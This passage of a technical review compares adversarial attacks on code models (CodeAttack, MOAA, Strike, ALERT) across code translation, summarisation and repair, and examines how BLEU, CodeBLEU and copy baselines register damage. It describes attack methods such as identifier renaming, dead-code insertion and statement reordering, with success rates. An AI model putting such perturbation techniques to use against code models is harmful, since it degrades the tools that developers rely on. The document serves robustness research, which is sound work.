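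In another example, similar typos in a French sentence meaning "It was in July 1969" reduced its similarity to 0.5446. The translation changed from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969." The translation's score didn't fall, because the reference began with "This is", so S is 0.5446 and the attack failed. Most readers would say the translation got worse, since it lost the month. The criterion is only as good as the similarity measure it uses. Michel and colleagues used chrF, which compares short sequences of characters, because it agreed with human ratings better than BLEU did, but its correlation with those ratings was only about 0.5 for English and 0.59 for French.

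They chose a relative loss to compare languages with different starting scores. One of their attacks lowered an older type of translation model's score by 25.4% for Czech, 25.5% for German and 25.6% for French. The model had started at about 46, 49 and 57 points, so these losses were roughly 12, 13 and 15 points. If the loss were measured in points, French would look the easiest to attack only because the model translated it best. The comparison between code translation and summarisation has the same problem, and the gap between the starting scores is much larger.

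For CodeAttack, the CodeBLEU similarity that Jha and Reddy report for the altered code can stand in for s_src. Adding the average relative drop gives a rough S of 0.97 for summarisation, 0.94 for translation and 0.83 for repair. Summarisation again scores highest, but only narrowly, because CodeAttack changed the PHP functions more than the other inputs. All three averages are below 1, so by this measure the attack typically damaged the input more than the output.

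CodeBLEU is a weak test of meaning, however. When CodeAttack changed `if (msgB < 0)` to `if (msgB = 0)`, the altered function's similarity to the original was 0.89, and the translation's score fell by 27%. That gives an S of 1.16, which counts as a success, although the altered C# doesn't compile. A better test for code would be to run both versions and compare what they do.

### Rankings from other attacks

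Three later studies attacked several tasks, but none included repair. Only one, *Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization for Contextual Adversarial Example Generation* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024), covers both translation and summarisation, and it reverses CodeAttack's ranking. It attacked the same three code models as CodeAttack, all now outdated, and used the same translation data.

The MOAA attack renames identifiers, searching for new names that damage the output while keeping the code similar to the original and changing few tokens. An attack on translation or summarisation succeeds if the CodeBLEU or BLEU score falls below half of its original value.

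By this rule, MOAA succeeded on 33% to 46% of the translation inputs and 50% to 95% of the summarisation inputs, depending on the model and language. For each of the three models, the summarisation rate was lowest for Python, but still higher than any translation rate. MOAA attacked GraphCodeBERT in both tasks, which avoids one of the flaws in CodeAttack's comparison.

Counting an attack as successful when it halves the score makes summarisation look easier to attack, as the relative drop does. With CodeT5's starting scores from the CodeAttack experiment, an attack would have to take 37 points off a translation's score to succeed, but only 10 off a summary's. A fixed threshold of, say, 15 points might have given quite a different result.

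The query counts in the same study suggest the opposite, that translation is easier to attack than summarisation, but they cover only successful attacks. MOAA needed an average of about 740 queries in translation and 990 in summarisation. Zhou and colleagues' averages exclude the roughly 60% of translation inputs on which MOAA searched and failed.

Du and colleagues also found summarisation to be the most vulnerable of their three tasks, but they did not compare it with translation or repair. The other two tasks were clone detection (deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing) and vulnerability detection (deciding whether code contains a security flaw). They attacked CodeBERT and two other models of the same generation, CodeGPT and PLBART. The average success rates were 52.25% in summarisation, 24.39% in clone detection and 22.62% in vulnerability detection.

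Success meant different things in different tasks. In the two detection tasks, the attack had to turn a correct label into a wrong one. In summarisation, it had to bring the BLEU score down to 0. Du and colleagues take a score of 0 to mean that the summary doesn't match the reference at all, but they use BLEU-4, which in its basic form is 0 whenever the summary and reference share no four consecutive words. "Gives the average score in a list" is a fair summary of the averaging function, but it would score 0 against "Returns the mean of a list of scores". Some of the successful attacks on summarisation may therefore have produced acceptable summaries, whereas a successful attack on detection always produced an error.

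The ranking also depended on the type of perturbation. Four of the five attacks rename identifiers. The fifth makes changes such as adding dead code or replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop, and it succeeded on average on 19% of inputs in vulnerability detection and 17% in summarisation. Renaming therefore explains why summarisation was so much easier to attack overall. In a further test on CodeBERT, a renaming attack called MHM could change only method names and parameters, but it still succeeded on up to 89% of summarisation inputs, compared with at most 20% in either of the other tasks.

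Summarisation also took the fewest queries to attack in this study, an average of 366 compared with more than 1,000 for each detection task. Du and colleagues explain that an attack can stop as soon as it succeeds, so a high success rate lowers the average. In CodeAttack's results, summarisation took by far the most queries, but the other tasks were translation and repair, which used short functions.

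In *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (September 2026), Duan, Lin and colleagues tested the same three tasks as Du and colleagues and found a different order of difficulty. Their attack, Strike, uses a large language model to insert dead code, rewrite loops and conditions, and reorder independent statements. If those changes fail, it also renames identifiers. Strike succeeded on 98.54% of the inputs in vulnerability detection, 73.51% in summarisation and 35.50% in clone detection.

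An attack again succeeded if it produced a wrong label or a BLEU-4 score of 0. Duan and colleagues attacked only code whose summaries initially scored above 0, since the others would have counted as successes without any attack.

The new attack is only part of the reason vulnerability detection moved from last place to first. Both studies also ran ALERT, an older renaming attack, against CodeBERT. In vulnerability detection, ALERT succeeded on 4.23% of the inputs in the 2023 study and 50.49% in the 2026 one. The studies used different datasets, and CodeBERT classified 98.70% of the Java test programs correctly in the first study but only 63.76% of the C functions in the second. A model that gets a yes-or-no question right less than two-thirds of the time probably gives many of its correct answers with a probability not far above one half, so a small change to the input can flip them. The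 success rate here may reflect how well the model had learned the task as much as how robust it is.

Duan and colleagues still tested Strike mainly on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5. They also attacked two newer models, and Strike succeeded on 99.96% of the inputs for one of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. That experiment covered only vulnerability detection, so their ranking of the tasks is based on the older models.

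The evidence that the altered code kept its behaviour is also stronger for some tasks than for others. For vulnerability detection, Duan and colleagues compiled and ran about 88% of the eligible functions in both versions, and more than 98% of the altered ones behaved like the originals. Counting only attacks that passed this test, the success rate was still above 96% for each of the three main models. The functions in the summarisation data are isolated snippets, so for these they relied on automatic checks of the code's structure, similarity scores and human ratings. Some of the successful attacks on summarisation may therefore have changed what the code does, in which case a different summary could be correct.

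## How BLEU and CodeBLEU register damage in each task

Each attack result above is the drop in a score that compares the model's output with a reference. The meaning of a drop depends on how the score works and on what a useless output would score. In repair, a model can get about 76 BLEU on a short function without repairing anything.

### Calculating BLEU

BLEU dates from 2002, when researchers needed a quick way to grade machine translation between human languages. It counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

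```
pₙ  =  matching n-grams in the output / all n-grams in the output
```

Each occurrence of an n-gram in the reference can match only once, a rule known as clipping. If the reference contains `int` twice, the output `int int int int` gets a single-token precision of 2/4 rather than 4/4.

BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP. With c for the length of the output and r for the length of the reference:

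```
BLEU  =  BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP    =  1               if c > r
BP    =  e^(1 − r/c)     if c ≤ r
```

Papers usually multiply the result by 100. The penalty is there because a very short output can have perfect precision.

Suppose a function should add 1 to a counter, but the programmer typed a minus sign. A repair model returns the faulty function unchanged:

```
reference:  int next ( int count ) { return count + 1 ; }
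output:     int next ( int count ) { return count - 1 ; }
```

Both have 13 tokens, so there is no brevity penalty. Only one token is wrong, but it belongs to two of the 12 two-token sequences, three of the 11 three-token sequences and four of the 10 four-token sequences. The score is:

```
(12/13 × 10/12 × 8/11 × 6/10)^(1/4)  =  0.336^(1/4)  =  0.761
```

The unrepaired function scores 76 BLEU even though it still counts in the wrong direction. If the model had fixed the bug by writing `return 1 + count ;`, all 13 tokens would match, but the changed order would break up more of the longer sequences, giving precisions of 13/13, 8/12, 6/11 and 5/10. This correct repair would score 65, 11 points lower than the unrepaired function.

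If the model had written only `return count + 1 ;`, every sequence would match, but the brevity penalty of e^(1 − 13/5), or about 0.20, would lower the score from 100 to about 20.

An unrepaired bug lowers BLEU even less in a longer function. The faulty averaging function from the start has 44 tokens and lacks only the three in `(double)`. Returning it unchanged scores 90 BLEU, and most of the missing 10 points come from the brevity penalty. An attack that stopped a model from making this repair would lower the score by 10 points, while the same failure on the counter function would lower it by 24, although the program stays broken in both cases.

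BLEU uses a geometric mean, which is zero if any of its factors is zero, so an output that shares no four-token sequence with the reference scores 0, however many single words match. This happens often with short sentences, so researchers smooth the score. Gros, Sezhiyan and colleagues (2020) describe several ways to do this in *Code to Comment "Translation"*. One, which they call BLEU-CN, adds 1 to the numerator and denominator of every fraction except the one for single tokens.

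Corpus BLEU also avoids zeros, by adding up the matches over the whole test set before dividing. In *Unified Pre-training for Program Understanding and Generation*, Ahmad, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) used corpus BLEU for translation and repair but smoothed BLEU for summarisation, so two scores called BLEU in the same paper can be different quantities.

### The four parts of CodeBLEU

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, objected that BLEU ignores the grammar and logic of a program. Their alternative is a weighted sum of four scores:

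```
CodeBLEU  =  α × BLEU
           + β × keyword-weighted match
           + γ × syntax-tree match
           + δ × data-flow match
```

In their main experiments each weight is 0.25.

The keyword-weighted match measures single-token precision, counting keywords such as `int` and `return` five times as much as other tokens.

For the syntax-tree match, a parser turns each program into a tree. Statements and expressions are its branches, and names and symbols are its leaves. Ren and colleagues remove the leaves to compare structure rather than naming. The match score is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the output.

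The data-flow match is the share of links in the reference's data-flow graph (the kind GraphCodeBERT uses) that also occur in the output. Variables get neutral names first, so renaming them consistently doesn't change the score.

CodeBLEU's syntax-tree and data-flow scores are the share of the reference's subtrees and data flows that also appear in the output, so extra code in the output doesn't lower them. If an attack made a model add useless statements to an otherwise good translation, only the two n-gram scores would fall.

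Ren and colleagues give two examples that show what CodeBLEU adds. In one, the output has a wrong type, an undeclared variable and a missing bracket. In the other, it differs from the reference only in the name of a local variable, so it is correct. BLEU barely separates them, with 75.43 for the broken program and 75.71 for the correct one. CodeBLEU gives 69.73 and 88.04. (The caption of the second example has lower scores, 68.14 for BLEU and 83.97 for CodeBLEU, without an explanation.)

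The counter function comes out differently. Its three keywords count as 15 tokens and the other ten as 10, so the keyword-weighted match is 24/25. The minus sign is normally a leaf of the tree, so the syntax-tree match is 100%. The value of `count` still comes from the same place, so the data-flow match is 100% too:

```
0.25 × 76.1  +  0.25 × 96  +  0.25 × 100  +  0.25 × 100  =  93.0
```

The unrepaired bug scores 76 BLEU and 93 CodeBLEU. In the two published examples, the keyword-weighted match is close to ordinary BLEU, which suggests that the software also counted longer sequences. If so, the CodeBLEU score here would be 88. Ren and colleagues recommend weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which would raise the 93 to 97.

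CodeBLEU can make an attack on translation or repair look more or less damaging than it is. The score will fall very little if the attack introduces wrong operators or numbers, although the program may now do something else entirely. A missing bracket that changes the whole syntax tree can lower the score a lot, even though a programmer could fix it quickly.

### What a model earns by copying its input

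Lu and colleagues tested a "model" that returns its input unchanged. Its score, the copy baseline, is a natural floor for repair and translation because it takes no skill to reach.

In program repair, copying the buggy code unchanged gets about the same BLEU score as a model's output. For functions of up to 50 tokens, copying scores 78.06 and CodeBERT scores 77.42, even though 16.4% of CodeBERT's outputs match the developer's fix exactly and copied code never does. For functions of 51 to 100 tokens, copying scores 90.91 and CodeBERT scores 91.07, with 5.2% of CodeBERT's outputs matching exactly.

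BLEU can also give the worse of two repair models the higher score. Ahmad and colleagues, who introduced PLBART, call exact match the critical metric for repair. On short functions, PLBART exactly matched the developer's fix 19.21% of the time, more often than CodeBERT, but its BLEU score was lower, at 77.02. On longer functions, PLBART had 8.98% exact matches to CodeBERT's 5.16%, and its BLEU score was again lower.

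Imagine an attack so effective that CodeBERT returned every short function unrepaired. Exact matches would fall from 16.4% to zero, and BLEU would rise by 0.64 points. The attacker's own edit complicates this a little, because the model would copy that too. In the counter function, suppose the attacker also misspells `next` in the input. A model that copies everything now scores 59 instead of 76, although it did exactly as much as before, which was nothing. (Whether the reference is still the right answer for such an input is a separate question.)

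A repair model's score can therefore fall for reasons that have little to do with repair. In the CodeAttack experiment, repair models lost about 9 points of CodeBLEU. Jha and Reddy did not report exact matches, so the models could have lost nearly all of their successful repairs or hardly any.

BLEU can fall much further in translation. Copying the Java input unchanged as the C# output scores 18.54 BLEU, and copying C# as Java scores 18.69. CodeBERT scores 79.92 from Java to C# and 72.14 from C# to Java, with 59% and 58% exact matches.

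Ahmad and colleagues also calculated the copy baseline in CodeBLEU, where it is much higher than in BLEU, at 34.20 for Java to C# and 43.04 for C# to Java. The two languages have similar syntax and functions keep the same data flow, so an untranslated copy already matches much of the structure. If the four weights were equal, the three parts other than BLEU must have averaged about 51 for C# to Java. This overlap can make CodeBLEU misleading. An older statistical system that translates phrase by phrase translated 16.1% of the C# functions exactly, but its CodeBLEU score was 43.48, less than half a point above copying.

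The table shows how far CodeBERT scored above an output that requires no skill. Copying the code makes no sense for summarisation, so for that task the table uses the scores Gros and colleagues measured for comments that belong to other functions.

| Task and score | CodeBERT | Exact matches | Output without skill | Its score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, short functions, BLEU | 77.42 | 16.4% | Copied input | 78.06 | −0.64 |
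| Repair, longer functions, BLEU | 91.07 | 5.2% | Copied input | 90.91 | 0.16 |
| Translation, Java to C#, BLEU | 79.92 | 59.0% | Copied input | 18.54 | 61.38 |
| Translation, C# to Java, BLEU | 72.14 | 58.0% | Copied input | 18.69 | 53.45 |
| Translation, Java to C#, CodeBLEU | 85.10 | 59.0% | Copied input | 34.20 | 50.90 |
| Translation, C# to Java, CodeBLEU | 79.41 | 58.0% | Copied input | 43.04 | 36.37 |
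| Summarisation, Java, BLEU | 17.65 | not reported | Comment from another project | about 3 | about 15 |
| Summarisation, Java, BLEU | 17.65 | not reported | Comment from the same class | about 21 | about −4 |

An attack can push a score below these floors, even to zero if the output is gibberish. But only the margin above the floor reflects the model's useful work, so the margin limits how much of that work an attack can destroy. The margin is 36 to 61 points in translation but almost zero in repair, at least when repair is measured in BLEU. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Ahmad and colleagues give a copy baseline for repair in CodeBLEU, though the counter function suggests that it would also be high.

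CodeBERT is now out of date, but the copy baselines don't depend on any model, so they still apply to current models evaluated on these datasets.

Scores also have a ceiling, usually below 100. When Ren and colleagues had programming experts translate Java functions into C#, the translations scored 84.75 CodeBLEU and 81.14 BLEU, and 63.5% matched the reference exactly. The 15 CodeBLEU points the experts lost mostly reflect the many ways to write the same function. CodeBERT scored 82.74 CodeBLEU on the same functions. Ahmad and colleagues print an example of such a mismatch from a task in which the model writes Java from a description. The model's output has a `return` statement inside an `else` block, while the reference has it after the `if` block, so the code differs even though it behaves identically.

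### Why summaries start near 20 BLEU

The summarisation models in the CodeAttack experiment scored about 20 BLEU before the attack, which would be very poor in translation. The scores are low partly because the datasets have only one reference per function, often a single short sentence, while a function can be described well in many ways.

The averaging function's reference might be "Returns the mean of a list of scores". Here are three possible outputs with their smoothed scores (BLEU-CN):

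| Output | Correct? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the average score in a list | Yes | 22 |
| Returns the name of the current user | No | 22 |
| Returns the sum of a list of scores | No | 66 |

The first output shares three of its seven words with the reference ("the", "a" and "list") and one of its six word pairs ("a list"). It has no longer sequence in common, so smoothing supplies the last two fractions. It is also one word shorter than the reference:

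```
e^(1 − 8/7) × (3/7 × 2/7 × 1/6 × 1/5)^(1/4)  =  0.867 × 0.253  =  0.219
```

The second output describes a different function, but it also shares three words and one word pair with the reference, so it gets the same score as the first. An attack that turned the first summary into the second would ruin it without lowering its score. The third output gets only the most important word wrong, yet it scores three times as high as the correct summary.

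Gros and colleagues used BLEU to measure how similar the comments on randomly paired methods are. They drew 5,000 pairs at each of several levels of closeness from the 1,000 largest projects on GitHub, and scored one method's comment against the other's. The average was about 3 BLEU for methods from different projects, a few points higher for methods from the same project, and about 22 for methods from the same class.

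A random comment from the same class thus scores about as well as many summarisation models did at the time. Gros and colleagues warn that the comparison is inexact, because their sample differs from the models' test datasets. Even so, a score of 20 isn't good evidence that a model has understood a particular function, because the model could have learned only the project's vocabulary and usual phrases.

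Code comments are full of stock phrases such as "returns true if" and "creates a new". When Gros and colleagues replaced the most frequent three-word sequences with random tokens, BLEU fell more for code comments than for English sentences from a German–English translation dataset. An attack that makes a model omit a stock opening phrase could therefore lower BLEU more than one that makes it name the wrong quantity.

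They also found a rough ceiling for BLEU by comparing the official descriptions of 40 pairs of methods that do the same job in different software libraries. The paired descriptions scored about 32 against each other, though they were unusually short, so the number is only a guide. If people who describe equivalent functions agree at a level of 32, a summariser that scores 20 is closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

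### The same summary under different versions of BLEU

"Gives the average score in a list" scores 22 with the smoothing used above and 0 without smoothing. It scores 20.0 with BLEU-DC and 22.8 with BLEU-ncs, two other versions that Gros and colleagues describe.

Average scores over many comments also depend on the version of BLEU. Gros and colleagues scored their 5,000 same-class pairs with seven versions and got results from 21.22 to 24.81. The way software splits text into tokens also changes the score. For the reference "calls function foo()" and the output "uses function foo()", treating each bracket as a separate token instead of keeping `foo()` whole raises the score by more than 15 points in one version and by nearly 40 in another.

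Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* that some papers had compared their own BLEU scores with published scores from a different version of BLEU. They also found a bug in a common software package that could produce scores above 100, sometimes above 700. Preprocessing the code differently changed the results by −18% to +25%.

The choice of BLEU version is probably a minor problem within the CodeAttack experiment, because the scores before and after an attack presumably come from the same version. Jha and Reddy's starting scores for Java summaries, 17.65 for CodeBERT and 16.47 for RoBERTa, are identical to those of Lu and colleagues, who used smoothed BLEU. *Understanding Code Semantics* (2023) notes that CodeT5's evaluation script comes from the same benchmark, and says it computes smoothed BLEU for each summary and then averages the scores.

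Differences in BLEU smoothing make success rates hard to compare between attack studies. Du and colleagues and Duan and colleagues counted an attack on summarisation as successful only if it reduced BLEU-4 to 0. With BLEU-CN, which is smoothed, an output scores 0 only if it shares no words with the reference, so the same attack on the same model could have a high success rate without smoothing and a very low one with it.

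### What nine points are worth

CodeAttack lowered summarisation models' scores by about 9 BLEU points and repair models' scores by about 9 CodeBLEU points. These losses are not equivalent, even though both scales run from 0 to 100.

Three quarters of CodeBLEU normally measures things that plain BLEU doesn't. Half of the total score depends on the syntax tree and data flow, and that half stays at 100% as long as both are intact. One wrong token in the middle of a 40-token function lowers a perfect BLEU score by about 7 points, whereas one wrong word in the eight-word summary above lowers it by 34.

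The relative drop divides the loss by the starting score, which assumes that a worthless output scores zero. A better comparison divides the loss by the model's margin over the floor, the score of an output without skill. The table does this for CodeAttack's main results, with floors of 43.04 for C# to Java translation and 3 for PHP summaries.

| Model | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
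| CodeT5 | 12.27 / 30.95 = 40% | 9.00 / 17.06 = 53% |
| CodeBERT | 17.02 / 28.12 = 61% | 8.88 / 16.76 = 53% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 27.99 / 23.76 = 118% | not attacked |
| RoBERTa | not attacked | 8.08 / 16.06 = 50% |

After the attack, GraphCodeBERT's translations scored 38.81, lower than copying the original C# would have scored, so the model lost more than its whole margin. This result makes the average loss larger in translation (73%) than in summarisation (52%). For CodeT5 and CodeBERT alone, the averages are 50% in translation and 53% in summarisation, which are too close to rank the tasks.

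These percentages are rough because the floors come from other experiments. Gros and colleagues measured Java comments and used a different smoothing method. If same-class comments were the floor, the summarisation models would have started barely above it. Jha and Reddy's CodeBERT also starts 8 points below that of Lu and colleagues in C# to Java translation and 14 points below it in repair, and this gap is unexplained. If the two teams calculated CodeBLEU differently, the copy baseline would shift too.

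No such percentage makes sense for repair in BLEU, since the margin there is close to zero.

Even translation and repair, which share a score, don't share a scale. Ren and colleagues asked ten people who know Java and C# to rate outputs from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The table shows the automatic systems:

| Task | System | CodeBLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Phrase-based | 45.71 | 3.25 |
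| Translation | Transformer | 61.14 | 3.77 |
| Translation | CodeBERT | 82.74 | 4.04 |
| Repair | LSTM | 80.81 | 1.38 |
| Repair | Transformer | 82.16 | 1.55 |
| Repair | CodeBERT | 83.85 | 2.02 |

The worst translation system was rated better than the best repair system, although its CodeBLEU score was 38 points lower. A gain of 37 points in translation went with a rating increase of 0.79, while a gain of just 3 points in repair went with an increase of 0.64.

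A one-point difference in CodeBLEU seems to matter roughly ten times as much in repair as in translation. If losses under attack worked the same way, losing 9 points in repair would be far worse than losing 19 in translation, and the published ranking would be reversed. That assumption is doubtful because the repair systems in the table differ mainly in how many bugs they fix, whereas an attack can also lower the score by making a model copy a typo. The ratings also cover only 50 inputs per task, and none of the raters saw the output of an attacked model.

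The damage in translation looks milder in the same table. CodeAttack reduced CodeT5's score for Java to C# from 87 to 67. A system with a score of 61 still got a rating of 3.77, not much below the 4.25 for human experts' translations. But an attacked model might make stranger mistakes than an ordinary weak one, so people might rate its output lower at the same score.

### Agreement with human judgement

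Ren and colleagues used these ratings to argue that CodeBLEU is better than BLEU. They calculated the Pearson correlation between each score and the human ratings, where 1 means that the two rise and fall together in a straight line:

| Score | Translation | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.940 | 0.923 |
| Exact match | 0.968 | 0.999 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.970 | 0.979 |

These correlations are all high, but each covers only four systems in translation or three in repair. Almost any score that puts three systems in the right order will have a high correlation. The BLEU correlation for repair also seems to be wrong. Recalculating it from the printed averages gives 0.982 instead of 0.923, while the same calculation reproduces the repair correlations for CodeBLEU and exact match. With the recalculated figure, CodeBLEU has no advantage over BLEU in repair.

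In program repair, exact match agreed best with the human raters. Ren and colleagues explain that these bugs are small and usually have a single fix, so the raters were in effect checking for that fix. The share of exact matches before and after an attack on repair would therefore be more informative than BLEU or CodeBLEU.

A correlation measured across systems is also weak support for an attack like CodeAttack, which relies on the scores of single functions. CodeBLEU could rank systems perfectly and still be a poor guide to whether one translation got worse, as the counter function shows.

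The evidence on summaries is more extensive and less favourable. *Reassessing Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Code Summarization Tasks* (Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova, 2021) compared automatic scores with human assessments of several summarisation techniques. According to *Out of the BLEU* (2022), the study found no statistically significant difference between models whose scores were less than 1.5 points apart, and none of the scores it tested could reliably replace human evaluation when the gap was under 2 points. For gaps of 2 to 5 points, METEOR and chrF, two other overlap measures, were highly reliable, but corpus BLEU remained unreliable.

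These thresholds help interpret CodeAttack's results, although Roy and colleagues compared different summarisers rather than one summariser before and after an attack. The losses of 8 to 9 points on PHP are outside the doubtful range. CodeBERT's loss of 2.96 points on Java summaries and RoBERTa's of 4.73 are inside it, so people might not have noticed that those summaries were worse. The differences between attacks are smaller still. On PHP, CodeAttack left the three models between 0.36 and 0.90 points lower than BERT-Attack did, which is too little to show that it is the stronger attack on summarisation.

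In *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization*, Haque and colleagues (2022) found that, for individual summaries, BLEU follows people's ratings of similarity less closely than other scores do. They suggest also reporting a score from SentenceBERT, a model that turns each sentence into a vector so that software can compare meanings. This score would count "mean" and "average" as close, which BLEU does not. *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (2023) also reports that such scores may suit code summaries better than word overlap.

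The choice of BLEU version also affects how well the scores agree with human ratings. Shi and colleagues had five annotators rate 300 generated summaries from 0 to 4 for closeness in meaning to the reference, and the annotators agreed very well with each other. Of six BLEU versions, BLEU-DC, which applies smoothing only where a precision is zero, came closest to their ratings. But even a version that matched the ratings perfectly would measure only similarity to the reference, which is a developer's comment and can itself be vague or out of date.

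Researchers can run generated code to check it, which they cannot do with summaries. *A Systematic Literature Review on Neural Code Translation* (2025) divides translation metrics into static ones such as CodeBLEU, which compare text or structure with a reference, and dynamic ones, which execute test cases. It also finds that recent datasets put more emphasis on the quality of their tests. Ren and colleagues argued in 2020 that running code was impractical as a general method, because every language needs its own compiler and the computation adds up. For the counter function, though, a single test that `next(1)` returns 2 is enough to reject the untouched bug, which scores 76 BLEU, and accept the reordered repair, which scores 65.

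## Which changes each task allows, and which output is then right

Suppose an attacker renames a variable in the counter function and the model's translation uses the new name. The translation is correct, but it no longer matches the reference. Jha and Reddy compared the outputs from before and after an attack with the reference for the original input, which counts every difference as damage, even one that a perfect model would produce. How often a correct output differs from the reference in this way depends on the task.

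### Invariance and equivariance

Invariance means that the output stays the same when the input changes. Equivariance means that the output changes in step with the input. Pei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics*, define both for a function f, an input x and a change g:

```
invariance:      f(g(x)) = f(x)
equivariance:    f(g(x)) = g(f(x))
```

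If a piece of code sets `x` to 2 and then `y` to 4, swapping the two statements doesn't change the result, so a bug detector should give the same answer for both versions.

For a harmless change such as a consistent renaming, ideal models for the three tasks would satisfy:

```
summarisation:   S(g(x)) = S(x)
repair:          R(g(x)) = g(R(x))
translation:     T(g(x)) = g′(T(x))
```

Here g′ is the same change made in the target language. If g renames `count` in the Java function, g′ renames it in the C# one.

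Other changes alter the program itself, and then the right output depends on what the change did:

| Change to the input | Right translation | Right repair | Right summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming a variable everywhere | Same program with the new name | Fixed program with the new name | Same summary, unless it mentions the variable |
| Changing an operator | Program with the changed operator | Original fix, since the edit either adds a bug, replaces the old one or removes it | New summary, because the function now does something else |
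| Deleting a token the program needs | Translation of the new program if it still compiles, otherwise debatable | Original fix with the missing token restored | New summary if the program still compiles, otherwise debatable |
| Swapping independent statements | Same program, in either order | Fixed program, in either order | Same summary |

A translation should reproduce the program it starts from, including its bugs. If an attacker changes `count + 1` to `count - 1`, the C# version should subtract too. If the altered input isn't a valid program, as with many of CodeAttack's samples, a translator could copy the mistake, correct it or report it, and the task's definition doesn't determine which is right.

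Even renaming isn't always harmless. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023), which covers swapped identifiers in Python, notes that a program can read its own source code, or refer to an identifier through a string that it builds while running. In a simpler case from C#, the call `next(count: 1)` stops compiling if the parameter `count` is renamed to `total`.

Reordering has limits too. Pei and colleagues rule out swapping two statements if one reads a variable that the other writes, if both write the same variable, or if one controls whether the other runs. In the averaging function, for example, the loop can't move above `int total = 0`.

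### When the right summary is debatable

A correct summary usually stays the same when code is changed without affecting its behaviour, but models' outputs often change. Pei and colleagues tested models that predict a function's name, which is in effect a very short summary. They reordered statements in ways that preserved the program's behaviour and measured how often the predicted name changed. It changed in 16% of cases for CodeT5, 31% for GraphCodeBERT, 18% for CodeLlama and 43% for GPT-4, all of which are now out of date. The rate for their own model was 0% by design, because its internal vectors move with the statements and its last step doesn't depend on their order.

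If a summary mentions a variable, renaming that variable should change the summary. For example, if `count` is renamed to `total`, "Adds one to count" should become "Adds one to total". This new summary is correct, but it scores 66 against the old reference with the smoothed BLEU used earlier.

A misleading function name makes it harder to decide which summary is right. Suppose an attacker renames `next` to `previous` but leaves `return count + 1` unchanged. A summary could describe what the code does ("Returns the next number") or what the name suggests ("Returns the previous number"). It could also point out the mismatch, which might be the most useful answer for a programmer. Scoring against the original reference favours describing what the code does. That is reasonable, but the reference comes from a developer's comment about what the function was for, and a reader of the altered code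 could reasonably conclude that the body is wrong and the name is right.

*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) shows that the code and the description in a single answer can contradict each other. Guzmán Lorenzo gave Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model, obfuscated JavaScript with wrong names in it. In a physics simulation, for example, the strength of a repelling force was named `attraction`. The model kept that name in all five runs when asked to deobfuscate the code, but in only one of five when asked for a fresh implementation. It also kept the wrong name in nine runs with instructions to check the names.

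In 15 of 17 runs where a wrong name remained in the code, the model still described the operation correctly in its comments or explanation. Its code was equivariant, as a translation should be, while its description had the invariance expected of a summary. Guzmán Lorenzo points out that keeping the decoded names can count as accurate source recovery, so it's not clear that the model made a mistake. The evidence covers only two programs, and he judged the descriptions himself, knowing which names were wrong.

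### Keeping the bug while changing the code around it

An attack on a repair model should leave the bug in place, because otherwise there is nothing to repair. For the faulty counter function, `next(1)` should still return 0 after the attacker's change. The right output is the fixed function with that change kept.

An attacker can remove a bug without changing what the function returns. If the attacker renames the faulty `next` to `previous`, the function still subtracts 1, but that now matches its name. A bug is a mismatch between what code does and what someone wanted it to do, and in this function the name is the only evidence of what anyone wanted.

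If an edit introduces a bug, a repair model should undo it. For example, if an attacker changes `total += score` to `total -= score` in the faulty averaging function, a good repair should restore the plus sign as well as add the missing `(double)`. The repaired code should reflect harmless edits (equivariance) but stay the same under harmful ones (invariance). A repair model therefore has to tell the two kinds of edit apart, whereas a translation model can carry both over.

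### The score of a perfect output

Take the correct 13-token counter function and rename `count` to `total`. A perfect translation uses the new name, but the reference still has the old one:

```
reference:  int next ( int count ) { return count + 1 ; }
output:     int next ( int total ) { return total + 1 ; }

(11/13 × 8/12 × 5/11 × 2/10)^(1/4)  =  0.476
```

The output scores 48 BLEU, so the attack appears to have lowered the score by 52 points, although the model made no error. Only two of the 13 tokens differ, but eight of the ten four-token sequences contain one of them.

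The scoring also rewards worse outputs. If the model changes the parameter to `total` but writes `return count + 1`, the function doesn't compile, but it scores 76 because only one token differs from the reference. A model that ignores the renaming and writes `count` in both places scores 100.

CodeBLEU reduces the penalty because its syntax-tree and data-flow parts ignore the names. With equal weights, the perfect translation scores 85:

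```
0.25 × 47.6  +  0.25 × 92  +  0.25 × 100  +  0.25 × 100  =  84.9
```

If the keyword-weighted part also counts longer sequences, as its published examples suggest, the score is about 74.

CodeAttack usually changes only one occurrence of a name. This can lower CodeBLEU more than a complete renaming does, because it breaks the data-flow link between the parameter and the place that uses it. If that is the only such link in the counter function, the half-renamed version scores 68, compared with 85 for the complete renaming.

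The penalty is smaller in a longer function. Renaming `total` to `sum` in the 47-token averaging function changes three tokens and lowers the BLEU score of a perfect Java translation to 83. Swapping the lines that set `total` and `count` instead lowers the score to 94, because every token and every pair of adjacent tokens still matches.

A perfect repair of the counter function also scores 48 after the renaming, so the penalty is the same as in translation. But when an operator edit changes `+` to `-`, a perfect translation keeps the minus sign and scores 76, whereas a perfect repair restores the plus sign and scores 100. Operator edits would therefore make translation look easier to attack than repair, even with perfect models.

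### References that no longer fit the input

Attacks on translation between human languages have the same problem. In *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe a Chinese sentence saying that "high and new technologies" had promoted the development of nations in Asia, Europe and America. An edited version credited "high-level leadership" with promoting their growth. The model translated the edited parts correctly, but its BLEU score against the original sentence's reference translation fell from 39.20 to 2.86.

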